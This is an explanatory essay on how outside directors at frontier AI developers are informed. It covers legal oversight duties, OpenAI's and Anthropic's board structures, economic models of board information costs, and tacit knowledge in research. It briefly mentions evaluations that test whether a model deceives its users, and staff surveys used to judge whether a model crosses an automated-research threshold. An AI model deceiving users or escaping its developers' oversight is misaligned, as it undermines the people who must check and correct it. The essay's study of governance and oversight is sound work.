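# Why frontier AI research is unusually costly for outside directors to understand

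## What outside directors at an AI developer do and how they are informed

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each has a board of directors, some of whom also run the company. Outside directors are board members who are neither employees nor managers of the company and have their main work elsewhere. They can dismiss a chief executive, and at OpenAI a committee of them can stop the release of a new AI system. Yet most of what they know about the company comes from the managers they oversee.

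Directors of banks and drug makers face the same problem. It is harder in frontier AI because much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten and known only to researchers, goes out of date within months, or is restricted by security rules, and because experts who see the same evidence may still disagree about it.

### What a board decides and who tells it

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has a law that puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. In practice, the directors hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget and broad strategy, oversee risk, and vote on very large transactions such as a merger, a share sale or a multi-year contract for computing capacity. They leave management to the executives, who choose which experiments to fund and which products to ship, and they hear about most of these decisions afterwards.

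An inside director already has the facts. Dario Amodei, for example, is both Anthropic's chief executive and a member of its board, and can ask its researchers directly. An outside director usually has another job or several other board seats, and sees the company at perhaps four to ten meetings a year. Companies want outside directors anyway, because someone whose salary does not depend on the chief executive will find it easier to say no to the chief executive. But the distance that makes outside directors independent also leaves them poorly informed about the company.

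Managers usually send outside directors a set of papers some days before each meeting, then present the main points in person and take questions. Committees of a few directors examine matters more closely. The audit committee, for instance, hires the external auditor (an accounting firm that checks the financial statements) and can meet its staff without managers in the room. Many large companies also have an internal audit team, which tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board. Directors can hire their own lawyers and consultants. Delaware law also gives each director a right to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, so a director who knows what to ask for can usually get it.

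These arrangements developed mainly to oversee companies' finances. Auditors apply accounting standards that large companies share, so a director who can read one company's accounts can read another's. No equally settled standard exists for a paper on whether an AI system is safe to release.

### The vocabulary of the papers

Board papers at an AI developer are mostly about models. A model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large collection of numbers instead of rules that programmers wrote by hand. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model does better on its training data and tasks. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and companies guard them because anyone who has them can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from one point in training. One product name may cover many checkpoints, which can behave differently.

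An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its user when that would help it finish a task. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company, often before any public release, so a company can run risks with a model the public has never heard of. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold.

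A typical question for a board might be whether the evaluations of a particular checkpoint show that it stays below a threshold in the safety framework, and whether staff should have been using it internally in the meantime. A director who knows these terms can follow the question, but needs more than the terms to answer it.

### What Delaware law expects directors to know

Two legal rules shape how closely directors must monitor a company. One, the Caremark duty, requires them to have a working channel for bad news. It is named after Caremark International, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud in the 1990s over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid about $250 million in all. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement and wrote that directors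 must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), ruling that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

For two decades such claims almost never survived an early motion to dismiss, but one did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had repeatedly received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no procedure requiring managers to raise it. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that its managers kept the board up to date on operations. The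 Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient. It treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream, and let the case go ahead. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX.

By analogy, model safety should count as mission critical at a company that makes little besides models. But the duty is easy to meet, because a plaintiff has to show bad faith. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. A board that schedules a quarterly safety report, reads it and follows up on warnings will nearly always have met the duty, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

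The other rule, section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts, provided the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Without such protection, few sensible people would join a board, because no director can check everything personally.

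The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied it to the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. They had approved the company's sale based on a twenty-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, without asking how he had arrived at the price. *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a severance payment at Disney, listed several ways a plaintiff can overcome the protection, such as showing that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

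The legally safe course for a director without technical training is to make sure that reports arrive, ask reasonable questions and trust qualified people. Neither rule requires a director to be able to tell a good evaluation from a poor one. The law sets minimum standards for the process and leaves directors to decide whether to make the effort to understand the research.

### OpenAI's two boards

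OpenAI's business sits in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and appoints and removes all its directors, though it holds only 26% of the equity, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. This arrangement dates from a restructuring in October 2025. The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which set the state Attorney General's conditions for not objecting, ties the foundation's control to a special class of shares.

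The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in that negotiation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, regards one as the most important. It requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the group had called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the charity's purpose.

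The most important power here belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. Under the California agreement, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked on AI standards in the US government, joined the committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

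Few corporate committees have two members who could do the technical work they oversee. Christiano, the new member, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The committee does not normally decide on releases, though. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in Altman's place makes the decision. The committee can only interrupt a release, and to do that its members have to learn in time about a problem that the company's own process has missed or judged acceptable. Directors' formal power can also fail for reasons unrelated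 to information. Directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, for example, but Altman returned four days later.

Membership of the two boards overlaps heavily. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap also has a practical benefit, because a foundation director who sits on the company's board sees the company's papers. Kolter's position is freer of conflicts of interest, but for the same reason it probably puts the chair further from the daily business.

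### Anthropic's board and the trust

Anthropic has a single board with seven seats, which two bodies fill. The company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Trading was due to start on November 19, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering, priced at $83 a share, had closed. The listing changed who votes for some of the directors, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept control of most seats.

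The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the seven co-founders hold a majority. Through a company set up for the purpose, the co-founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary shares, including the public, divide the remaining 49.9% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, hold a class of shares with no vote on general matters.

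Unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date, the founders' share can expire. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, and that its votes follow the split among the ordinary shares if most of the founders cannot agree how to use it.

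loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out who held which seat shortly before the listing. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sat for the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital for the preferred shareholders. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust could therefore fill a majority of the seats, but its choices made up only three of the six directors actually sitting, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The vacancy was still there in late October.

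Four of those six were outside directors. They know finance, consumer technology, venture investing and drug regulation, but none made a career in AI research. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is about as close as another industry comes to deciding whether a risky product is ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

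The trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth position was vacant. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

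The trust has limited control over one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, if the trust names a director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can withhold approval and send the matter to an employee vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

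The trust's main power is to choose directors, though it can also give advice. Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Under the charter before the listing, the company also had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees are one step further from the research than the directors. They have to judge whether the directors are overseeing the company well, yet they rely partly on those same directors for information about the company.

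It is unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model must go to Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to explicitly require this. OpenAI's arrangement is firmer on this point because its agreement with California names both the committee and its power. The two companies also differ in what their directors may weigh. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

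Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee. Listing therefore guarantees some outside scrutiny of the company's accounts but not of its model evaluations.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At three other developers, frontier AI is one of several businesses among which the board must divide its time. Alphabet's board oversees Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses as well as Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through special shares. Meta's board oversees a social media and advertising company whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has super-voting shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic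 is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026, so its board now oversees the Grok models as well as launches and satellites.

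## What information costs a director and how the cost is measured

Outside directors rarely pay for information themselves, because the company pays for the board papers, lawyers and consultants. Directors do spend time and attention on it, and they sometimes lose goodwill, since repeated requests can annoy the managers who have to answer them. The company also loses research time when a researcher spends, say, two days preparing a paper for the board.

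### Four parts of the cost

Suppose a developer's staff find that a new model can solve 12 of 40 hacking tasks. To use that result, an outside director has to obtain it, understand it, check it and keep it current.

Obtaining the result means learning that the test took place and getting someone to share the outcome. Understanding it means working out what 12 out of 40 implies, for example whether such a model would help a criminal who could not do the tasks alone. Checking it means finding out whether the number is right and whether the paper omits anything important, which requires a source other than the paper's author. Keeping it current means noticing when the company has changed the model so much that the number no longer describes it.

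A director has to learn that information exists, obtain it, and understand it, and money spent on one of these steps does not take care of the others. A consultant can make a paper easier to understand but cannot explain a test that managers never mentioned. Delaware's inspection right makes documents easier to obtain but not easier to understand.

### What a fact is worth

Whether information costs too much depends on what it is worth. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a defect that would cost 100, and stopping the release costs 20 whether or not the defect is there. Approving loses 10 on average and stopping loses 20, so a director with no further information would approve. A director who knew whether the defect was there would stop the release only if it was, losing 20 one time in ten, or 2 on average. Perfect information therefore saves 8 on average, and is worth no more than that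 in hours, fees and delay combined.

Real checks miss some defects. A check that finds half of them and never raises a false alarm has a 5% chance of finding a defect, in which case the board stops the release, and a 5% chance of missing one. The first outcome adds 1 to the average loss and the second adds 5. The average loss is then 6 instead of 10, so the check is worth 4.

False alarms quickly reduce the check's value. If the check also flags one sound release in ten, the needless stops cost another 1.8 on average, which leaves the check worth 2.2. If it flags a little over one sound release in five, it is worth nothing. At that rate a flagged release has only a 20% chance of containing the defect, the probability at which stopping and approving cost the same.

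This arithmetic can include all four parts of the cost. If half of all defects enter the model after the test, the same check finds only a quarter of all defects, and its value drops from 4 to 2. If managers then report a bad result only half the time, the value drops to 1. A director would do better not to read the paper if understanding it would take more than 1 unit's worth of time.

The value of looking also depends on what the director believed beforehand. If the director sees a 1% chance of a defect, perfect information is worth 0.8. At 20% it is worth 16, the maximum in this example, because that is where the director is least sure what to do. So a director who thinks a defect very unlikely has a good reason not to look, and that belief may have come from the managers.

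### A law that forced companies to add outsiders

Economists long had trouble showing that outside directors affect a company's performance. Companies choose their own boards, and a company in trouble may add outsiders in response, so a simple comparison mixes up cause and effect. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used a change in American law to get around this problem.

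The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals, required the audit committees of listed companies to consist entirely of independent directors, meaning people who take no fee from the company except for serving on the board. In 2003, stock exchange rules began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board. In their 2007 draft, the three economists reported that 36% of the companies in their sample had audit committees in 2000 that would have broken the new law. Between 2000 and 2005, these companies raised outsiders' share of board seats by about 11 percentage points more than the rest did, because of the new requirements and with little connection to how their businesses were doing.

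The economists also needed to measure how hard each company was for an outsider to understand. They could not ask the directors of a thousand companies, so they turned to stock analysts, who forecast companies' quarterly earnings from outside. They used three measures: the number of analysts who published forecasts, which they took as a sign of how much information was available; how widely the forecasts differed; and how far the average forecast was from the earnings the company then reported. They ranked the companies on each measure and averaged the rankings into an index of information cost.

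Duchin and colleagues first used whether each company had been out of line with the law in 2000 to predict how much its share of outsiders would rise. They then compared the predicted rise with the change in performance. Across all companies, adding outsiders made no reliable difference. When they let the effect vary with the index, it was large, positive at one end of the index and negative at the other. The table gives the draft's estimates for raising outsiders' share of seats by ten percentage points. Tobin's Q is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

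| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Stock return, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9 points higher | 19% higher | 88 points higher |
| Medium | no clear change | 6% lower | no clear change |
| High | 3.9 points lower | 31% lower | 69 points lower |

The gains and losses roughly cancel, which would explain why earlier studies that lumped all companies together found so little.

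The estimated effects are so large that they are hard to believe. On a ten-member board, ten percentage points is one seat, so giving one more seat to an outsider would have to move a five-year stock return by 88 points. When the economists left out the first step and compared changes in boards with changes in performance, the gain in return on assets at companies with low information costs was about a sixth as large. They took this as a sign of how misleading ordinary comparisons are. But their method relies on the assumption that breaking the rule in 2000 affected later performance only through the board. The draft's regressions also have no separate term for information cost, so if hard-to-forecast companies simply did worse after the stock market peak of 2000, some of that decline would look like an effect of outsiders.

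The direction of the effect is more credible. The 2010 article again reports that performance improved where information costs were low and worsened where they were high. Companies also seem to have followed a similar pattern before the law changed. In 1996, outsiders held 62% of the seats at companies with low information costs and 55% at those with high costs. By 2005, that gap had narrowed to two points.

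Some companies met the new rules without replacing anyone. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that the legal definition let them relabel a sitting director as independent. A relabeled director knows the company as well as before, so part of the apparent influx of ill-informed outsiders came from reclassifying directors who were already on the board.

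In their index, Duchin and colleagues treated information cost as a fixed trait of each company, and fewer than 2% of their companies moved between the low and high groups over the five years. However, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) studied a rule change that forced some boards to become more independent. They found that the gap in knowledge between insiders and outsiders changed at the affected companies, and concluded that companies can adjust their openness to suit their boards. This is mildly encouraging for an AI developer's board because it suggests that at least part of the information cost depends on the company's choices.

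### Why insiders do not tell everything

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, explain how well-meaning outsiders could lower profits. In their model the board chooses the scale of the business, though this could stand for any strategic decision. The best scale is the sum of two numbers, *a* and *p*. Insiders learn *a* on the job. Outsiders can learn *p*, which covers things like conditions outside the company, but only by making an effort. Profit falls by the square of the distance between the chosen scale and *a* + *p*. Insiders enjoy running a bigger business, so if left alone they choose a scale that is too large by an amount *b*.

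The arithmetic is simplest if the two sides never communicate. Insiders in control know *a* but have to guess *p*, and they overshoot by *b*. Their average loss is the variance of *p* (the average squared error of the guess) plus *b* squared. Outsiders in control who have learned *p* do not overshoot, but they have to guess *a*, so their average loss is the variance of *a*. If the variance of *a* is 9, the variance of *p* is 1 and *b* is 2, insiders lose 1 + 4 = 5 and outsiders lose 9, so the owners are better off if the insiders decide, despite their bias. If *b* is 4, insiders lose 17 and the outsiders should decide.

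In the full model, insiders and outsiders tell each other some of what they know, but not all of it. Outsiders discount what they hear because they know that insiders want a larger business. The side in control can also hand a decision to the other. Oddly, outsiders may therefore work harder to inform themselves when insiders control the board, because insiders will not hand decisions to uninformed outsiders, whereas outsiders in control can decide without informing themselves.

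Harris and Raviv treat the effort of learning *p* as a measure of how unusual the company is, meaning how hard it is to apply general business lessons to it. A director who has run a drug company can apply that experience much more easily at another drug company than at an AI developer. In their model, one outside director who has learned *p* can tell the others, so each is tempted to leave the work to someone else. The temptation grows with the number of outsiders, so a bigger group may know less per person.

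However much effort outsiders make, though, they can learn *a* only from insiders. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, ask when a chief executive would choose to tell them. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and the same information makes it better at both.

Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper models the dealings between a board and its chief executive as a sequence. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The company then faces an unusual decision, such as which of many projects to pursue. The chief executive learns something relevant that the board may not know and decides whether to share it. The board gathers some information of its own and chooses how hard to monitor. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers; otherwise, the chief executive chooses with the board's advice.

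A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but runs a greater risk that the board will take over the decision. A more independent board monitors more closely, which increases that risk. Past a certain degree of independence, the chief executive stops sharing, and shareholders may do better with a friendlier board that is told more. The trade-off disappears if one board advises and a separate one monitors, as in the two-tier systems of some European countries, because the chief executive can then share information with the advisers without helping the monitors intervene.

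A board may not be able to get the information it needs by punishing a chief executive's silence. Adams and Ferreira note in a footnote that directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what information they need. This is the hardest part of obtaining information, since a director cannot ask for a test's results without knowing that someone ran the test. The chief executive may also honestly have nothing to tell, so a board that punished every silence would sometimes punish an honest executive.

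Strictness also has an advantage. *Biased Boards* (2024), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a later model in which a board can learn by examining the company's data or by talking with the chief executive. An aggressive board has more reason to examine the data, while a friendly one communicates better with the chief executive. Which board learns more depends on how much of the important information is in the data.

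These results come from theoretical models of boards, and real chief executives have legal duties and reputations that discourage them from withholding information. Still, the reasoning fits OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee well. The committee can halt a release, which gives managers a motive to tell it less than they would tell a friendly adviser. If the theory is right, the committee will need sources of information other than what managers volunteer.

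### How much a board can take in

Even if managers told the board everything, directors would still have to read it, and Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016), in *Are boards designed to fail?*, doubt that they could. They treat a board as a group of people who obtain, process and share information, and ask whether a qualified and motivated group could monitor a large company continuously. An account of one director's costs leaves out the sharing. What one director has understood is no use to the board until the others understand it too, and explaining it takes up meeting time.

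*Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (FM magazine, 2016) summarizes for practitioners ten barriers identified in a review of almost 300 articles. Some concern the individual director, such as a demanding job elsewhere or a career in a different kind of business. Others concern the board as a group, such as infrequent meetings and a habit of deferring to the chief executive. The rest come from the company's size and complexity. The article uses the example of General Electric, which in 2015 had more than 300,000 employees in businesses from aviation to water treatment. Its board of part-time directors met 13 times that year.

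The review concludes that some companies may be "too big to monitor", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016). It suggests that boards do better as advisers and in short periods of concentrated work, such as replacing a chief executive or judging an acquisition.

A single release decision is the kind of short burst of work that a board can handle, but the review is pessimistic about continuous work such as overseeing a research program. An AI developer is far smaller than General Electric, so its size is less of a barrier. The distance between the directors' careers and the work is probably the most important barrier. Boivie and colleagues would expect Anthropic's outside directors, none of whom made a career in AI research, to need longer than usual to learn what matters.

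*Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that the average board of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, met 7.7 times in 2024, slightly less often than twenty years before. It cites an industry study which found that a director of a large company receives about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or around twenty seconds a page. Over 7.7 meetings, that comes to about 27 hours a year of reading for full board meetings. In another survey it cites, 57% of directors had trouble picking out the key messages in their board papers, and 42% said that managers were not open enough about bad news.

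Companies often answer that committees do the extra work, and Shapira and colleagues checked this claim. Amazon gave one of its committees responsibility for environmental and social issues, but the committee still meets four times a year, as it did before. At 24 of the largest American companies, the total number of board and committee meetings fell from about 38 a year in 2015 to about 35 in 2023. A committee that takes on a new subject without adding hours has less time for its old ones.

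They argue that expertise does not solve this. Experts read faster and know what to skip, but they too can read only so much. Even if every director understands every paper, the board still needs time to discuss them together. A paper on model safety competes for that time with the budget, executive pay and the next share sale. Boards also tend to give time to subjects on which a regulator or an investor might later fault them, which need not be the most important ones. The shortage of time is worst at companies like Alphabet, where models are one business among several.

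### Applying the measure to AI developers

The index that Duchin and colleagues built to measure how costly a company is to understand does not work well for AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because it depends on earnings forecasts. An analyst can forecast subscription revenue accurately without knowing whether a model deceives its users. A bank's capital ratio or a drug maker's trial results bear on both safety and profit, so earnings forecasts for those companies reflect some information about safety. Earnings forecasts for an AI developer reflect much less information about safety.

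The index could even give a low score to a company whose technology is hard to judge. Many analysts followed Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes, so it would probably have ranked among the easier companies to understand. But those analysts were forecasting earnings, not assessing whether the aircraft's flight-control software was safe. Analysts also cover Alphabet and Meta closely, but their forecasts depend mostly on advertising, so a low score would be little evidence of how hard the companies' AI models are to judge.

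There is hardly anything to measure for the specialist developers. A forecast can be tested only against a reported quarter, and the errors don't mean much until there are several quarters to compare. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, and OpenAI has no trading history. Any early score for Anthropic would partly reflect how new the stock is, since analysts need time to learn any company.

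The same three measures could in principle apply to safety. Someone could count the outsiders who have tested a developer's models, measure how widely their predictions about a model's behavior differ, and later check how often those predictions were wrong. The last step would be the hardest, because a model's most serious failures may be rare or go unnoticed, whereas companies report earnings every quarter.

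Duchin and colleagues measured profit and share prices, but much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. A board that rightly stopped a bad release would look worse in their data, because the company would lose the sales and the data would not include the harm the board prevented. Their result gives some reason to expect outside directors to make worse business decisions at companies they cannot easily understand, but it is weaker evidence about whether such directors would protect the public.

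In the earlier example, suppose that only 30 of the defect's cost of 100 falls on the company and the public bears the other 70. A director who counts only the company's losses would expect a loss of 3 from approving blind and 2 with perfect information, so the information is worth 1 instead of 8. If the company's share were below 20, the information would be worth nothing, because stopping the release would cost the company more than the defect. OpenAI's directors must set stockholders' interests aside in safety decisions, so they should count the full 100. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' interests against the public's, and no rule fixes how much of the public's loss they should count.

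## Research knowledge that is hard to put into a board paper

Harris and Raviv's model assumes that insiders could tell the board everything they know about the business but choose to hold some of it back. But AI researchers rely every day on some knowledge that they could not write out for a director even if they wanted to.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and Polanyi worked out how sharply. At a given tilt, a cyclist going half as fast must turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

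The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career studying how scientists teach each other such skills. Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters because a board can pay a researcher to write down only the knowledge that can be put into writing.

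### Learning to build a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the spread of the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, two years after first running one. Someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days, with at most about £2,000 of parts and instruments. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He then interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

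Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period.

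Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had a working laser that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

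The laboratories also deliberately withheld information because they saw each other as competitors. None refused a visit outright, but hosts would answer only the questions a visitor thought to ask. One scientist described this as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins learned of the tactic only by asking detailed technical questions. One laboratory showed Collins equipment that it had kept from a visiting physicist, presumably because a sociologist was not a competitor. An outside director is not a competitor either and may get similar access, but needs enough technical knowledge to ask about what the hosts leave out.

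The evidence therefore mixes knowledge that people could not write down with knowledge they preferred to keep to themselves. Written accounts also improved. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although an American team that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors. AI developers change their methods so quickly that few are ever documented in such detail.

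### Judging a bomb design

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories for a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The basic physics was public by then, and designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, running programs of up to a million lines. But the designers said the programs left out important physics, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the test explosion came within 25% of it.

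Designers filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and how a weapon would respond to age or temperature. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, and took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers.

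Weapon designers at the Livermore laboratory also used judgment to settle routine questions. Each month, factories sent them 150 to 200 reports per weapon system about parts with a nick or a scratch, and the designers decided whether the flaw mattered. A manager who saw only the word "acceptable" on a report could not have checked the decision. A board told that a model's remaining flaws are acceptable is in much the same position.

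In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy the design. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war.

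Until testing stopped, nuclear explosions regularly showed the weapons designers how wrong they had been, which gave them an advantage over people who judge AI safety.

### Where AI researchers rely on it

Training a large model involves many choices that theory does not settle. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Too high a rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate wastes computing power. Researchers must also decide how strictly to filter the data and how much computer code to mix with ordinary prose. They try out mixtures on small models and then have to guess whether the results will hold for a model many times larger. A technical report usually gives the final settings but not the failures that led to them.

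During training, staff watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall over time. If it jumps, they have to decide whether the run will recover. They risk either abandoning a good run or spending millions of dollars on a ruined one. Meta trained its OPT-175B model mainly in late 2021 and published the team's logbook in 2022, an unusually open record of such decisions. In about two months, the staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. When the loss shot up, they found they could recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. A reader of the logbook learns what the team did but would still struggle to know when to do the same.

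A training run that looks stuck may be about to succeed. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described small networks that memorized a set of arithmetic examples, made no visible progress on new ones for a long time, and then learned the general rule.

Researchers rely most on judgment when they choose experiments, because a developer has more ideas than it has the computing power to test. Senior researchers decide which promising small results deserve a large run. A director can see how much computing power each project received, but not whether the company abandoned a better one.

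Much of this work leaves records, such as code, settings files and logs of every run. But a newcomer, like the group with the electrode equations, lacks a sense of which entries matter.

### Staff judgment as evidence on a safety threshold

Under its safety framework, Anthropic treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a warning sign, because very fast progress could outpace safeguards and upset the balance of power between countries. The company had long relied on tests made up of research tasks. In May 2025 it added a survey for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Four members of its technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic asked them whether it could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and by how much it raised their productivity. The model would stay below the threshold if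 fewer than half said yes and the median estimated productivity gain was under threefold. None of the four said yes.

Answers from four people are weak evidence about what a whole research staff thinks. Even if a quarter of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model could do the job, four chosen at random would all have said no nearly a third of the time.

In February 2026, Anthropic questioned 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. It relied more heavily on their answers because the model had reached the top of most of the task-based tests. The main question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the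 model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic was expected to correct its report. The survey's design was also a problem, because the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported a unanimous no. A director could not have used such an answer in the earlier example of a release decision, where the board should stop the release once the chance of a defect passes 20%.

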